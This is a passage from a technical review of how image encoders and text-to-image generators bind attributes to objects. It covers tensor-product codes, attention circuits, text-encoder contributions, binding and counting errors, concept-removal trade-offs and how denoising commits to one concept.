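CLIP has to fit a whole scene into one vector, so it needs some way of binding within that vector. In their study of binding, Uselis and colleagues compared formulas that predict the vector for a two-object scene from a list of its colours and shapes. The additive formula sums one learned vector for each of the four values. Another adds a product for each object,

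v(colour₁) ∘ v(shape₁) + v(colour₂) ∘ v(shape₂),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product. A third formula adds a single product of all four vectors. The researchers fitted the formulas on some objects, meaning combinations of colour and shape, and tested them on scenes made up entirely of others.

They first applied these formulas to small models they had trained from scratch to match scenes with descriptions. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to reliably recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough. With 125,000, performance on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

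For the models that generalised, the additive formula predicted which colours and shapes were present but not which belonged together. Adding products of the vectors to the formula fixed this, and the product of all four vectors worked best. Across about 500 models, those that recognised unseen objects more accurately also fitted this formula better. The correlation doesn't prove that the models multiply anything internally. The best formula also mixes the two objects in one product, so its good fit is evidence for multiplication but not for a separate code for each object.

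CLIP and DINOv2 did not fit. With the best formula, recognition of unseen objects stayed near zero, although recognition of single concepts was good. Even flexible neural networks trained to predict the vectors from the same lists reached only 17% for CLIP's image vectors, 10% for DINOv2's and 21% for CLIP's text vectors. Both encoders record which colour belongs to which shape, since a classifier trained on their vectors can recover the pairing. But they seem to record it differently for each combination, which would explain why CLIP's image and text encoders often disagree about it.

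These codes are also harder to edit when objects share attributes. On rendered scenes, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vector for one object from CLIP's image vector and added the vector for another. The result was closest to the intended new scene every time when the two objects in the scene had different colours and shapes, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or a shape.

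### Attention as a sum of products

In a generator, cross-attention combines the vectors of the words with the positions in the picture, and the result has exactly the form of a tensor product code. Let a(t) be the list of weights that all positions give to token t, and v(t) the token's value vector. The output of the layer for the whole grid is

Σₜ a(t) ⊗ v(t),

so the words supply the fillers and the places in the picture act as roles. If "red" has high weights only where the cube is and "blue" only where the sphere is, the layer has bound the colours correctly.

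The formula doesn't explain how the weights become high in the right places, especially at the start, when the picture is pure noise. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced how small generators do this for spatial relations. They trained latent diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two shapes, with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". The dataset had three shapes, two colours and eight directions, each with several wordings, and the captions often left out the colours.

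The researchers compared several ways of encoding the caption. The simplest gave each token a fixed random vector. These vectors don't encode grammar or the similarity between related words, so the image model has to learn the relations itself. Adding a second vector for each token's position in the caption gave the model the word order.

With word order, the largest model placed the objects correctly in 84% of pictures and put the right colour on each shape in 86%. Without it, these shares fell to 21% and 42%. The failure is unavoidable because, without word order, a caption and its swapped version consist of the same set of vectors, and cross-attention ignores their order. All the models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour belonged to which shape, and finally spatial relations.

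The colour results are harder to interpret because, according to the paper's description, the first shape in a training caption was always red and the second always blue, although some test prompts reversed this. The models could therefore have used colour as a clue to word order. The experiments also left no combinations out of training, so they reveal a mechanism for familiar scenes but don't test compositional generalisation.

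### A two-stage circuit

An attention layer contains several heads, each computing its own queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues had more than ten million attention maps to search for the relevant heads, so they grouped the image positions by object and the tokens by type, and averaged the attention between groups over the denoising steps. In the largest model with random vectors and word order, they found two heads that work in sequence.

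The first head links places in the picture to the relation words. The transformer adds a position vector to every point of the grid, and the head learns to match these vectors with those for words such as "above". For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the canvas and weakens smoothly towards the bottom. The map of match strength for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". Because the match depends only on position and text, the head can work from the first denoising step. It then adds a vector to the points with the strongest match, which tags them as the place for the first object.

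The second head links the tagged points to a shape word. If the first object in the caption is a square, the points with its tag attend to "square" and receive the information needed to draw one. This head is most active a few steps later. It works the same way for every direction and for both objects, so the model has separate, reusable parts for the relation and for the shape.

In this test, removing the first head's attention to the relation words reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while removing other heads made almost no difference. Random placement would be correct about one time in eight, so the model must have had another, weaker source of information about the relations. Removing the second head's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy only from 90% to 76%, which also suggests some redundancy.

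To test whether the heads work in sequence, the researchers added the first head's output to the position vectors and fed the result directly to the second head. The tagged positions then attended to "square". Without the tag, their attention showed hardly any pattern. This confirms the link between the heads, although the test measured attention and did not generate an image.

The circuit appeared in the three larger sizes of the model. The smallest version had no such head and almost never got the relations right.

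### A different circuit with a pretrained text encoder

When Wang and colleagues used T5, a pretrained language model, as the text encoder, the image model instead learned to use the vector for the second shape word, such as "circle" in "red square is above blue circle". T5 had already encoded the relation in that vector. Masking the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour pairing and relations by 50%, while masking the relation words had little effect on the pictures.

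Within that vector, the relation was roughly one term in a sum:

v*(circle) ≈ v(second shape) + v(second colour) + v(first shape) + v(relation).

The sum explained 73% of the variation in T5's vectors for the second shape word. The relation term accounted for 12%. After the image model's first processing of the text, its share rose to 21%, more than that of any other term. One head then turned the relation term into a gradient across the canvas, much as the first head does with random vectors. The researchers also subtracted the term for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added three times the term for "lower right". In their examples, the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

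A sum works here because it describes only one token. The terms for the first and second objects differ, so the vector for "circle" can contain "above" and "first shape: square" without ambiguity about which object is which.

The table shows how often the largest models placed the objects correctly with different wordings. The first wording follows the format of the training captions.

| Wording | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
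|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84.3 | 80.8 | 75.9 |
| square above circle | 82.3 | 60.8 | 76.2 |
| square is above the circle | 86.2 | 49.8 | 78.2 |
| square above the circle | 84.2 | 40.0 | 76.8 |
| the square is above the circle | 83.3 | 52.9 | 79.4 |

With T5, adding one "the" to the prompt reduced accuracy from 81% to 50%, although the colours remained on the right shapes. The extra word shifted the vector for the second shape in a direction that overlapped with the relation terms, so the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second on a canvas 128 pixels wide. With the original wording, offsets in different directions nearly cancelled out, and the average was less than one pixel. This is a precise form of aliasing, because a change with no spatial meaning moved the code towards that of a different relation.

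Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to storing the relation and the object in the same vector, but their results with CLIP complicate this explanation. The model with CLIP's text encoder also depended mainly on the second shape word, and removing two heads that used its relation term brought accuracy close to chance. Yet adding "the" did no harm. Storing a relation in an object's vector is therefore not enough to make a model fragile. How much an irrelevant word shifts that vector, and in which directions, must also matter.

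The table is a better guide to the models' accuracy than the abstract, which describes it as near-perfect. The researchers also examined PixArt-Sigma, a released model of similar design, which had any real success with only 8 of 30 object pairs. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation words and some from the nouns. A released model may therefore use a mixture of the two circuits, though this evidence comes from a single prompt.

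### Evidence that the text encoder assembles phrases

In a released model, the text encoder could do much of the binding before the image model starts. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) looks for this by taking the text encoder's vectors after every fourth layer, applying the encoder's final normalisation, and generating images from the result. It tests Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP text encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

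In DeepFloyd, single objects first appeared correctly somewhere between layers 4 and 16, and objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20. Prompts with two coloured objects produced correct images only around layers 20 to 24, the end of the encoder. At earlier layers, the images often contained the right objects and colours but combined them wrongly. In one case, a raccoon, a rocket, blue and pink all appeared, but the rocket turned blue only at the final layer. Toker and colleagues compare the early layers to a "bag of concepts".

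Processing through more layers didn't always help. In about 80% of the failures on simple prompts with a relation or one coloured object, the picture was correct at an earlier layer. Some failures with two coloured objects had a different cause. When asked for a black bird and a green bear, the model drew a black bear at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

These results suggest that the encoder gradually attaches colours to objects. However, the generator was trained only on vectors from the last layer, so its mistakes with vectors from earlier layers could be partly due to their unfamiliar format.

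Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, tested the text encoder's role by changing vectors from its last layer. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, and the padding vectors contain information about the prompt. Using prompts such as "blue apple", they removed the colour's influence from different vectors. When they removed it from the end marker and the padding, the model drew realistic apples in their usual colour. When they removed it only from "apple", the prompted colour could still appear. In prompts with two objects, the attention maps of the padding vectors covered both, which is a likely way for colours to leak between them.

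They then corrected the text embedding without changing the generator. They added a direction for the object's own colour to each object word's vector and subtracted the directions for the other objects' colours, estimating these directions from five similar objects. On 240 prompts with two coloured objects, human raters found the correct colour on 74.0% of objects, up from 59.1% without the correction. As in the T5 circuit, placing an attribute inside the object's own vector helped the generator bind the attribute to that object, so part of this older model's failure came from the text encoder.

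### Evidence that the image model can do it alone

Newer generators can often match attributes to objects with much less contextual information from the text encoder. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed context from the text embeddings of released models, without any retraining, by replacing each token's vector with the average of its vectors in unrelated sentences. For "a red cube", the vector for "red" came from sentences about other red things, so it contained nothing specific about cubes.

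They tested three versions. The first averages over every use of a token. The second keeps the pieces of a word together, so that "cu" and "be" are averaged only where they form "cube". The third does this too, but uses only sentences in which the word is in the same position as in the prompt, because the encoders' vectors contain information about word order. It resembles the random vectors with word order that Wang and colleagues used, except that here the generators had never been trained on such input.

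Each cell in the table gives two GenEval scores, the first with the full embedding and the second with the richest contextless version. GenEval is a benchmark that uses object detection to check pictures against prompts.

| Model | Two objects | Position | Colours of two objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 / 77.5 | 27.8 / 23.8 | 52.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 63.9 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 90.4 / 88.8 | 31.6 / 36.3 | 54.8 / 55.1 | 70.4 / 70.7 |
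| FLUX.2 Klein | 92.7 / 58.9 | 62.4 / 55.8 | 66.8 / 49.5 | 82.3 / 71.3 |

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 lost little or no accuracy when they had only the words and their order instead of the full embedding, so their image models must be able to work out from these which colour belongs to which object. Both models still got the colours of two objects right only about half the time.

FLUX.2 scored highest of the three with the full embedding and dropped the most without it. Its scores for two objects and their colours fell sharply, so it seems to depend on context from its text encoder, a language model. The unfamiliar averages could also have lowered these scores, but a general breakdown is unlikely because its score for single objects stayed at 99.7.

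Spingarn and colleagues also had a vision-language model compare pairs of pictures. In most tests, it rated the picture from the richest contextless version as equal or better at least 65% of the time, but on long, detailed prompts the figure fell to between 42% and 57%. This measure is generous because the model was instructed to count two equally poor pictures as a tie.

With older U-Net models, contextless pictures bore no relation to the prompts and were equal or better in only 4% of cases for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Since even the basic content was missing, these results are weak evidence about binding in particular. A fairer comparison used a small transformer and a small U-Net, both trained on the same simple scenes with the same T5 encoder. The figure was 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net, so the design of the image model seems to matter.

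### Where the binding happens

The image model always has to complete the binding, because only it has a spatial map of the picture. The amount of binding the text encoder does beforehand varies. Wang and colleagues' model with random vectors learned to place both objects without help from a pretrained encoder, so such an encoder isn't necessary in principle. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, editing a few word vectors corrected many colours, so the encoder's contribution was important there.

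The contextless experiments show what a generator can do without context, which may differ from what it does with it. The model that Wang and colleagues trained with T5 had the relation words in its input but mostly relied on the second shape word instead. FLUX.1 might likewise use context normally and fall back on word order only when the context is missing. One could test this by giving it the words in one order and the context from the swapped prompt, then checking which of the two the picture matches.

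## What the errors of large models reveal about their codes

A generator's mistakes are also evidence about its code. Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, and the model draws a blue cube and a red sphere. A model with a conjunctive code could lose an object or draw a different one, but it has no separate colours to swap. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that swapped features are a sign that the model represents objects using shared parts it can't reliably bind.

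Wrong colours are evidence of swapping only if they tend to come from other objects in the same prompt. A model with a conjunctive code might also draw a blue cube instead of a red one, if the code gave similar patterns to all cubes. But it should then draw green cubes just as often, even when nothing else in the prompt is green.

Swaps are harder to interpret in text-to-image models, because the prompt already lists colours and shapes as separate words. Given "a red cube and a blue sphere", a generator that loses the word order could use its patterns for "blue cube" and "red sphere" even if it stores every combination as a whole. A swap therefore shows that colour and shape were separate somewhere between the prompt and the picture, but not that the generator has reusable parts for them.

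### Feature triplets

Campbell and colleagues took their hypothesis from research on human vision. People who briefly see a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square, an error that psychologists call an illusory conjunction. Attending to one object at a time prevents it. The researchers suspected that image models make similar errors because they process all the objects at once.

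Researchers tested four text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, and Google's Parti and Muse. They asked for pictures of one to ten items from 100 categories, half foods and half animals, and had people count the items. Accuracy was very high up to about five items and dropped sharply from six. People reach a similar limit, at four to six items, when they have no time to count one by one.

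Seven identical apples have no differing features to swap, so this result provides little evidence about binding. The researchers also tested models that take images as input, and varied how much the objects in the images differed. Those models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike, as one would expect if similar objects interfere with one another.

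The second experiment tested binding. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. A model that mixes up which colour goes with which shape may produce a yellow X. The researchers wrote prompts for scenes of everyday objects with varying numbers of triplets, and people judged the pictures. The four models made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets.

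This fits the hypothesis, but the measure is indirect. The error score was the number of changes needed to turn the description of the picture into the requested one, so it included missing and extra objects as well as swaps. Scenes with more objects also tend to contain more triplets. A red cube and a blue sphere contain no triplet, although they are the standard example of a pair whose colours get swapped. Adding a red sphere and a blue cube creates four triplets, but swapping colours in that scene can only produce more copies of objects the prompt already mentions.

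### The leading models of late 2026

Newer models do much better on simple prompts. Scores on the GenEval benchmark have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). The benchmark has become less informative as a result, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) warns that its rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences. Its scoring program is also outdated. *EPIC* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.5 to check 227 pictures that the program had marked as failures, and found correct ones in every category, including colours, counts and positions.

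Hu and colleagues wrote 801 much harder prompts. One is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. To grade the picture, a vision-language model draws a box around each die and checks the boxes, and a short program then counts the dice and adds up their numbers. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the picture met every requirement. "Consistency" covers requirements such as a comic character wearing the same hat in every panel.

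| System | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Consistency | All nine skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 17.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 10.4 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 18.4 | 9.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 27.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 40.5 |

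GPT-6 Astra is a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 23 times, which may explain the model's lead on quantities. However, its pictures were less attractive, and it still failed most prompts. Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that models would fail, and many of these combine several skills, so the low scores don't measure binding alone. The scores also predate GPT-Image-2.6, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) on 4 November.

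*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports separate scores for scenes with many attributes and scenes with many relations, and every model scored lower on relations. Google's original Nano Banana, for example, scored 77.9 on attributes and 72.6 on relations. Comparing scores between studies is risky, however. The open model Qwen-Image's published scores were 79.6 and 65.6, but it scored 91.0 and 80.0 when the researchers retested it with their own grading setup.

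A model can keep track of which object is which and still get a spatial relation wrong. "To the left of the car" can mean the viewer's left or the car's own left, and to draw the car's own left, a model has to work out which way the car is facing. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) found that models drew the relation correctly in 63% to 65% of cases from the viewer's perspective, but in only 36% to 47% from the object's.

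### Why counts fail past ten

Image models produce less accurate counts as the requested number rises. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, asked nine systems for 1 to 100 objects. They estimated the count in each picture with detection programs and scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for smaller relative errors. None of the five commercial systems reached 0.75 for requests of up to 25 objects, and all five scored 0.16 or less for 76 to 100. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they don't represent OpenAI's current models. People also disagreed about the counts in the most crowded pictures, so the scores above 50 objects are rough.

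Wadhwa and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't involve overlapping codes. Suppose that a picture has room for M separate objects and the model puts each of n objects in a random place. Objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number of missing objects is

n − M·[1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ] ≈ n(n − 1) / 2M,

where the approximation holds if n is small compared with M. With M = 100, the model loses on average 0.4 of 10 objects, 1.8 of 20 and 6.9 of 40, so doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss. Coordinated placement should reduce the loss, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher (0.45) than prompts for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). But crowding can't explain pictures with too many objects.

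A model can also fail to represent the number itself. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave five open models pairs of prompts that differed only in the number, and started both pictures from the same noise. People then counted the objects without seeing the prompts. Among pairs whose counts differed, the prompt with the larger number would produce more objects 50% of the time if the number had no effect. For requests of two to eight objects, it did so in 80% to 99% of these pairs. For requests of 12 to 25, the share was 78% for Qwen-Image and 73% for a small version of FLUX.2, but 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev.

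In Stable Diffusion 3.5, changing a large number in the prompt kept the layout of the picture but altered the count in no consistent direction. Writing the same number in digits instead of words altered the count about as much. Yet Yue and Vance could read large numbers from the text encoder's conditioning in the right order, and the number word affected the first denoising steps. The codes for "twelve" and "twenty-five" were therefore distinct when they reached the generator, but the generator did not turn the difference into more objects. A test of the text embedding alone would miss this form of aliasing.

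Yue and Vance also started Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects. It then drew the exact number in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The model can therefore draw many separate objects when given a layout, so crowding can't be the only reason for its wrong counts.

### Rare examples, weak encoders and vague prompts

Swapped attributes and wrong relations could also come from the training data, the text encoder or the wording of the prompt. The MOSAIC experiments showed that unfamiliar combinations are harder to draw.

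Models trained on the same pictures can differ in how well they bind, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. In Wang and colleagues' small transformers, accuracy on pairings and spatial relations depended heavily on the text encoder.

Some encoders are weak on relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes a test in which CLIP matched a picture against its correct caption and a version with the spatial relation changed. CLIP scored the wrong caption higher 66% of the time. This is worse than chance, so something else about the altered captions, such as more familiar wording, may have raised their scores. The result applies only to CLIP's single vector for the whole caption, and most generators receive the token vectors instead.

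Better text conditioning reduces the errors. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, a new form of conditioning raised Qwen-Image's score from 91.0 to 95.5 for scenes with many attributes and from 80.0 to 87.7 for scenes with many relations. But the text encoder can't cause every failure, since Spingarn and colleagues found that removing context from the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 hardly changed how often the models got colours right.

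Vague wording matters most when the prompt leaves something to work out. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score more than doubled when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. The largest gain, from 6.5% to 55.8%, was on prompts that required a calculation, which the language model could do in advance. But on spatial prompts the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, and a different rewriting program hardly changed the overall score. The prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" isn't vague, so a model that swaps these colours must have some other problem.

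### Supporting evidence from models that read images

A model that reads images receives pixels, which don't separate colour from shape. If it swaps features, the separation can't have come from a prompt. Researchers can also measure the codes of open models directly, which Campbell and colleagues couldn't do with the commercial models they tested.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL single coloured shapes and compared the resulting codes with two ideal patterns. In an ideal conjunctive code, each combination of colour and shape resembles only itself, while in an ideal compositional code, objects that share a colour or a shape are partly similar. The similarities between the model's codes correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. When asked to find a particular object, the model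 attended mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* links this overlap to errors. The researchers averaged activations to get a vector for each of 36 coloured shapes, then asked three models whether a target shape was present among up to 40 others. The models more often missed a target that was present, or reported one that was absent, when its vector was similar to another object's. The correlation between accuracy and the target's similarity to the most similar other object was −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

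Like those of Lu and colleagues, these correlations are for groups of trials and would be weaker for single trials. Objects that share a feature also look more alike, so the vectors may partly reflect how hard the picture is. In a test with colours, however, the similarity of colour vectors predicted a model's confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66), which suggests that the vectors add some information beyond visual similarity. Both measures predicted the model's choice of colour about equally well.

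The researchers also replaced the vector for one colour with that for another, and the models then reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of attempts on photographs. This shows that the vectors affect which colour the models report, but the researchers didn't test whether reducing the overlap would prevent errors. Haputhanthri and colleagues came closer to such a test by training models to give the coordinates of objects one at a time. This eliminated binding errors, as one would expect if the errors arise when a model handles similar objects together.

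All this is indirect evidence about generators. Qwen-Image uses a version of Qwen2.5-VL as its text encoder, but the experiments measured Qwen2.5-VL's codes for pictures, not for prompts. A generator also has to put red in the right place, which recognising a red square doesn't require.

### Associations that override the prompt

When a model puts the wrong colour on a cube, the colour often comes from elsewhere in the prompt. In other errors, which *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls latent concept misalignment, the model draws something the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers prompted Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and SDXL with "a tea cup of iced coke", and all three drew the drink in a glass. Iced coke usually comes in a glass in training pictures, and this association overrode the prompt.

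To find more cases, the researchers had GPT-3.5 suggest pairs of concepts similar to 50 examples that people had chosen. They generated 20 pictures for each of the 499 pairs it produced, and for 272 pairs none were correct. They attributed 173 of these failures to a concept that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Since they were looking for failures, these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

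The glass suggests that the model's code for iced coke is partly conjunctive and includes the drink's usual container. But the model can separate the drink from the glass. Zhao and colleagues gave SDXL only the concept that it tended to lose, such as the tea cup, for the first denoising steps, and then the full prompt. They used an automatic score to adjust the length of the first phase. With this method, SDXL drew more than half of the 173 pairs correctly at least once in 20 attempts. Some of that improvement could be luck, since the researchers had selected pairs with no successes. But another method, which adjusts the model's attention, helped little on the same pairs, so luck probably played a small part.

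Newer models still have trouble with strong associations. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) tested Nano Banana Pro on unusual versions of one-of-a-kind things. When asked for a pentagon-shaped Moon, the model drew a pentagonal figure that wasn't the Moon. When asked for the pyramids of Giza with a paisley pattern, it spread the pattern over the whole picture. In the second case, the model also failed to confine the pattern to the right object, so association alone doesn't explain the error.

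### One word with two meanings or two jobs

Given the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a wooden bat in 11 of 12 pictures, whereas a reader would settle on one meaning. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, wrote 17 prompts with ambiguous words, and about 80% of the pictures showed both meanings. They chose prompts that produced this effect, so the figure doesn't apply to ambiguous words in general. More specific wording usually removed the problem. For example, "a fruit bat" gave only the animal.

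A single adjective could also affect two objects. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Across six such pairs of prompts, the property appeared on the wrong object in 97% of pictures, compared with 15% for control prompts that left out the source of the property. Nouns could have the same effect. "A zebra and a street" usually produced a pedestrian crossing, but "a zebra and a gravel street" didn't.

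In the gold fish image, the model applied "gold" to both objects, as expected if the concept is a reusable part that isn't bound to one object. The bat is evidence against a discrete code in which each word activates exactly one symbol. Chefer and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion had blended the two meanings of "crane" in a single machine. DALL-E 2 usually drew the meanings as separate objects.

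Rassin and colleagues also tried a prompt without any ambiguous word, "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". It produced both a bird and a construction crane. They suggest that the model maps the description to a concept and then also draws that concept's other meaning. But the bird and the machine have similar shapes, which could have contributed.

A model can make fewer of these errors because it follows prompts less well. DALL-E mini, a much smaller model, drew only the more common meaning of each word. Stable Diffusion made such errors less often than DALL-E 2, but it also ignored more of the prompt. A lack of swaps and double meanings therefore doesn't prove that a model has a good code.

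### Overlap as a limit on removing a concept

If concepts share parts of a code, removing one of them should affect the others. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for making a model unable to draw a concept such as a horse. With some methods, the model can still draw a horse when the prompt mentions only a jockey at a racetrack. Other methods prevent this but also make the model worse at drawing donkeys. The researchers argue that both problems come from overlap between concepts.

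They measured this overlap in the cross-attention activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each prompt, they averaged the activations of the middle block over all positions, halfway through denoising, which gives one point per prompt. A concept's region R consists of the points for all prompts that produce it, plus everything within a radius ρ of those points. The overlap coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

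κ = vol(R_target ∩ R_others) / vol(R_target).

The researchers estimate κ from samples instead of calculating volumes. For horse, they start with ten related concepts and keep those whose average activations are closest to horse's, such as donkey and mare. They set ρ to the median distance between the horse points. The estimate is the share of horse points that have at least one point from these concepts within distance ρ. It was 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

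The theorem links κ to the damage. Its first assumption is that moving an activation by some distance changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most L times that distance. If the edited model may draw a horse with a probability of at most ε, an activation that used to produce horses must therefore move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The second assumption is that the edit moves every activation in the horse region by some minimum distance. Where other concepts occupy the same region, their activations move too. Their average displacement γ must then satisfy

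γ ≥ κ·(1 − ε)/L.

If κ is above zero, no method can remove the horse completely and leave all the other concepts where they were.

The argument is weakest where it infers damage to other concepts from shared regions. κ is a share of the horse region, but γ is an average over prompts for other concepts, so converting one into the other requires a further regularity assumption. The first assumption also implies that a donkey prompt with the same activation as a horse prompt would be equally likely to produce a horse. The argument about real donkeys therefore depends on activations that are close to those for horses but not identical, and an edit might in principle separate the two.

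The experiments support the trade-off without proving that it is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues tested 13 removal methods on the five concepts. No method both removed the target from more than 90% of the pictures whose prompts named it and kept more than 80% of the model's original accuracy on neighbouring concepts. STEREO removed the most targets, 99.8%, but kept only 18% of the accuracy on neighbours. UCE kept 89% of that accuracy but removed only 81% of targets. SAeUron, which switches off features from a sparse autoencoder, removed 78% and kept 59%, with large differences between concepts. Finding a feature for "horse" evidently doesn't guarantee that one can remove only horses.

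Damage also increased with overlap. The model kept 32% of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts after STEREO removed castles, but only 2% after it removed dogs. In activation space, the neighbours of castle moved 76 units and those of dog moved 257. The ratio of these distances is 0.30, the same as the ratio of the two overlap estimates, which closely matches the theorem. However, four of the five concepts have similar overlaps, so castle largely determines the trend. For five further concepts, with overlap estimates from 0.37 to 0.83, average accuracy on neighbours fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

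The estimates are more useful as rankings than as absolute values. Castle's overlap was 0.77 at denoising step 10 of 50 but 0.27 halfway through. Overlap also doesn't show what two concepts share. Horses and donkeys have similar bodies, but they also appear in similar fields, and averaging over positions mixes the animal with its surroundings.

Tests on newer models indicate that overlap can arise in the generator as well as the text encoder. In SDXL, the text embeddings of nine of ten concepts overlapped with those of others. FLUX's T5 encoder showed no measurable overlap for any of the five main concepts. Yet when the researchers removed dog, cat or castle from FLUX, the model kept only 36% to 41% of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts, compared with 95% to 99% on unrelated ones. They couldn't measure κ in FLUX's generator because their estimate was close to 1 even for unrelated concepts.

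## How denoising settles on one concept or a mixture of two

The activations for horses and donkeys overlap in Stable Diffusion, but a finished image usually shows one animal or the other. Denoising changes the image in small, smooth steps, and a toy distribution with only two clean images shows how such steps can lead to distinct outcomes.

### Two peaks

Suppose that every clean picture x₀ is a single number, either −1 or +1, with equal probability. (Two narrow peaks at these values behave almost identically.) Adding noise with standard deviation σ gives x = x₀ + σ·ε. The ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean pictures that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is:

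D(x) = w₊·(+1) + w₋·(−1), with w₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²)) and w₋ = 1 − w₊.

This simplifies to D(x) = tanh(x/σ²), an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1/σ² in the middle.

| Noisy value x | D(x) at σ = 3 | D(x) at σ = 1 | D(x) at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

At σ = 3 the curve is nearly flat, and the denoiser returns values close to 0 for all these inputs. At σ = 0.3 the curve is nearly a step, and a small difference in x determines which of the two peaks the output is close to.

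The score is (D(x) − x)/σ². Near the middle, D(x) is about x/σ², so the score points towards 0 when σ is above 1 and away from 0 when σ is below 1. The distribution of noisy values therefore splits from one hump into two as σ falls below 1, which physicists call symmetry breaking. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) describes evidence for it in trained image models. Image quality stays about the same if the sampler skips the highest noise levels and starts from a bell curve with the right mean and covariance, which makes sense if the distribution has only one hump at those levels.

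Individual samples settle on one concept more gradually. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, w₊ is also the probability that a sample now at x will end at +1. For a sample at x = 1, this probability is 56% at σ = 3, 88% at σ = 1 and 99.97% at σ = 0.5. Without fresh noise, a sample never crosses the middle, so the starting noise alone determines where it ends.

A gap in the data is therefore enough to produce distinct outcomes, even without a discrete code inside the network. This complicates the test of gradually moving a code from "cube" to "sphere", because denoising could make the picture change suddenly even if the code is continuous.

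### When a trained model commits

If the peaks lie at −d and +d, the split happens at σ = d. Concepts that look very different should therefore separate at higher noise, and so earlier in generation, than concepts that look alike.

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, tested this with NVIDIA's EDM model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Khilar paused the generation of 320 pictures at 12 noise levels and restarted it 12 times from each pause. A decision counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome at that level and at every lower one. The choice between a vehicle and an animal was settled below a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class only below 1.1.

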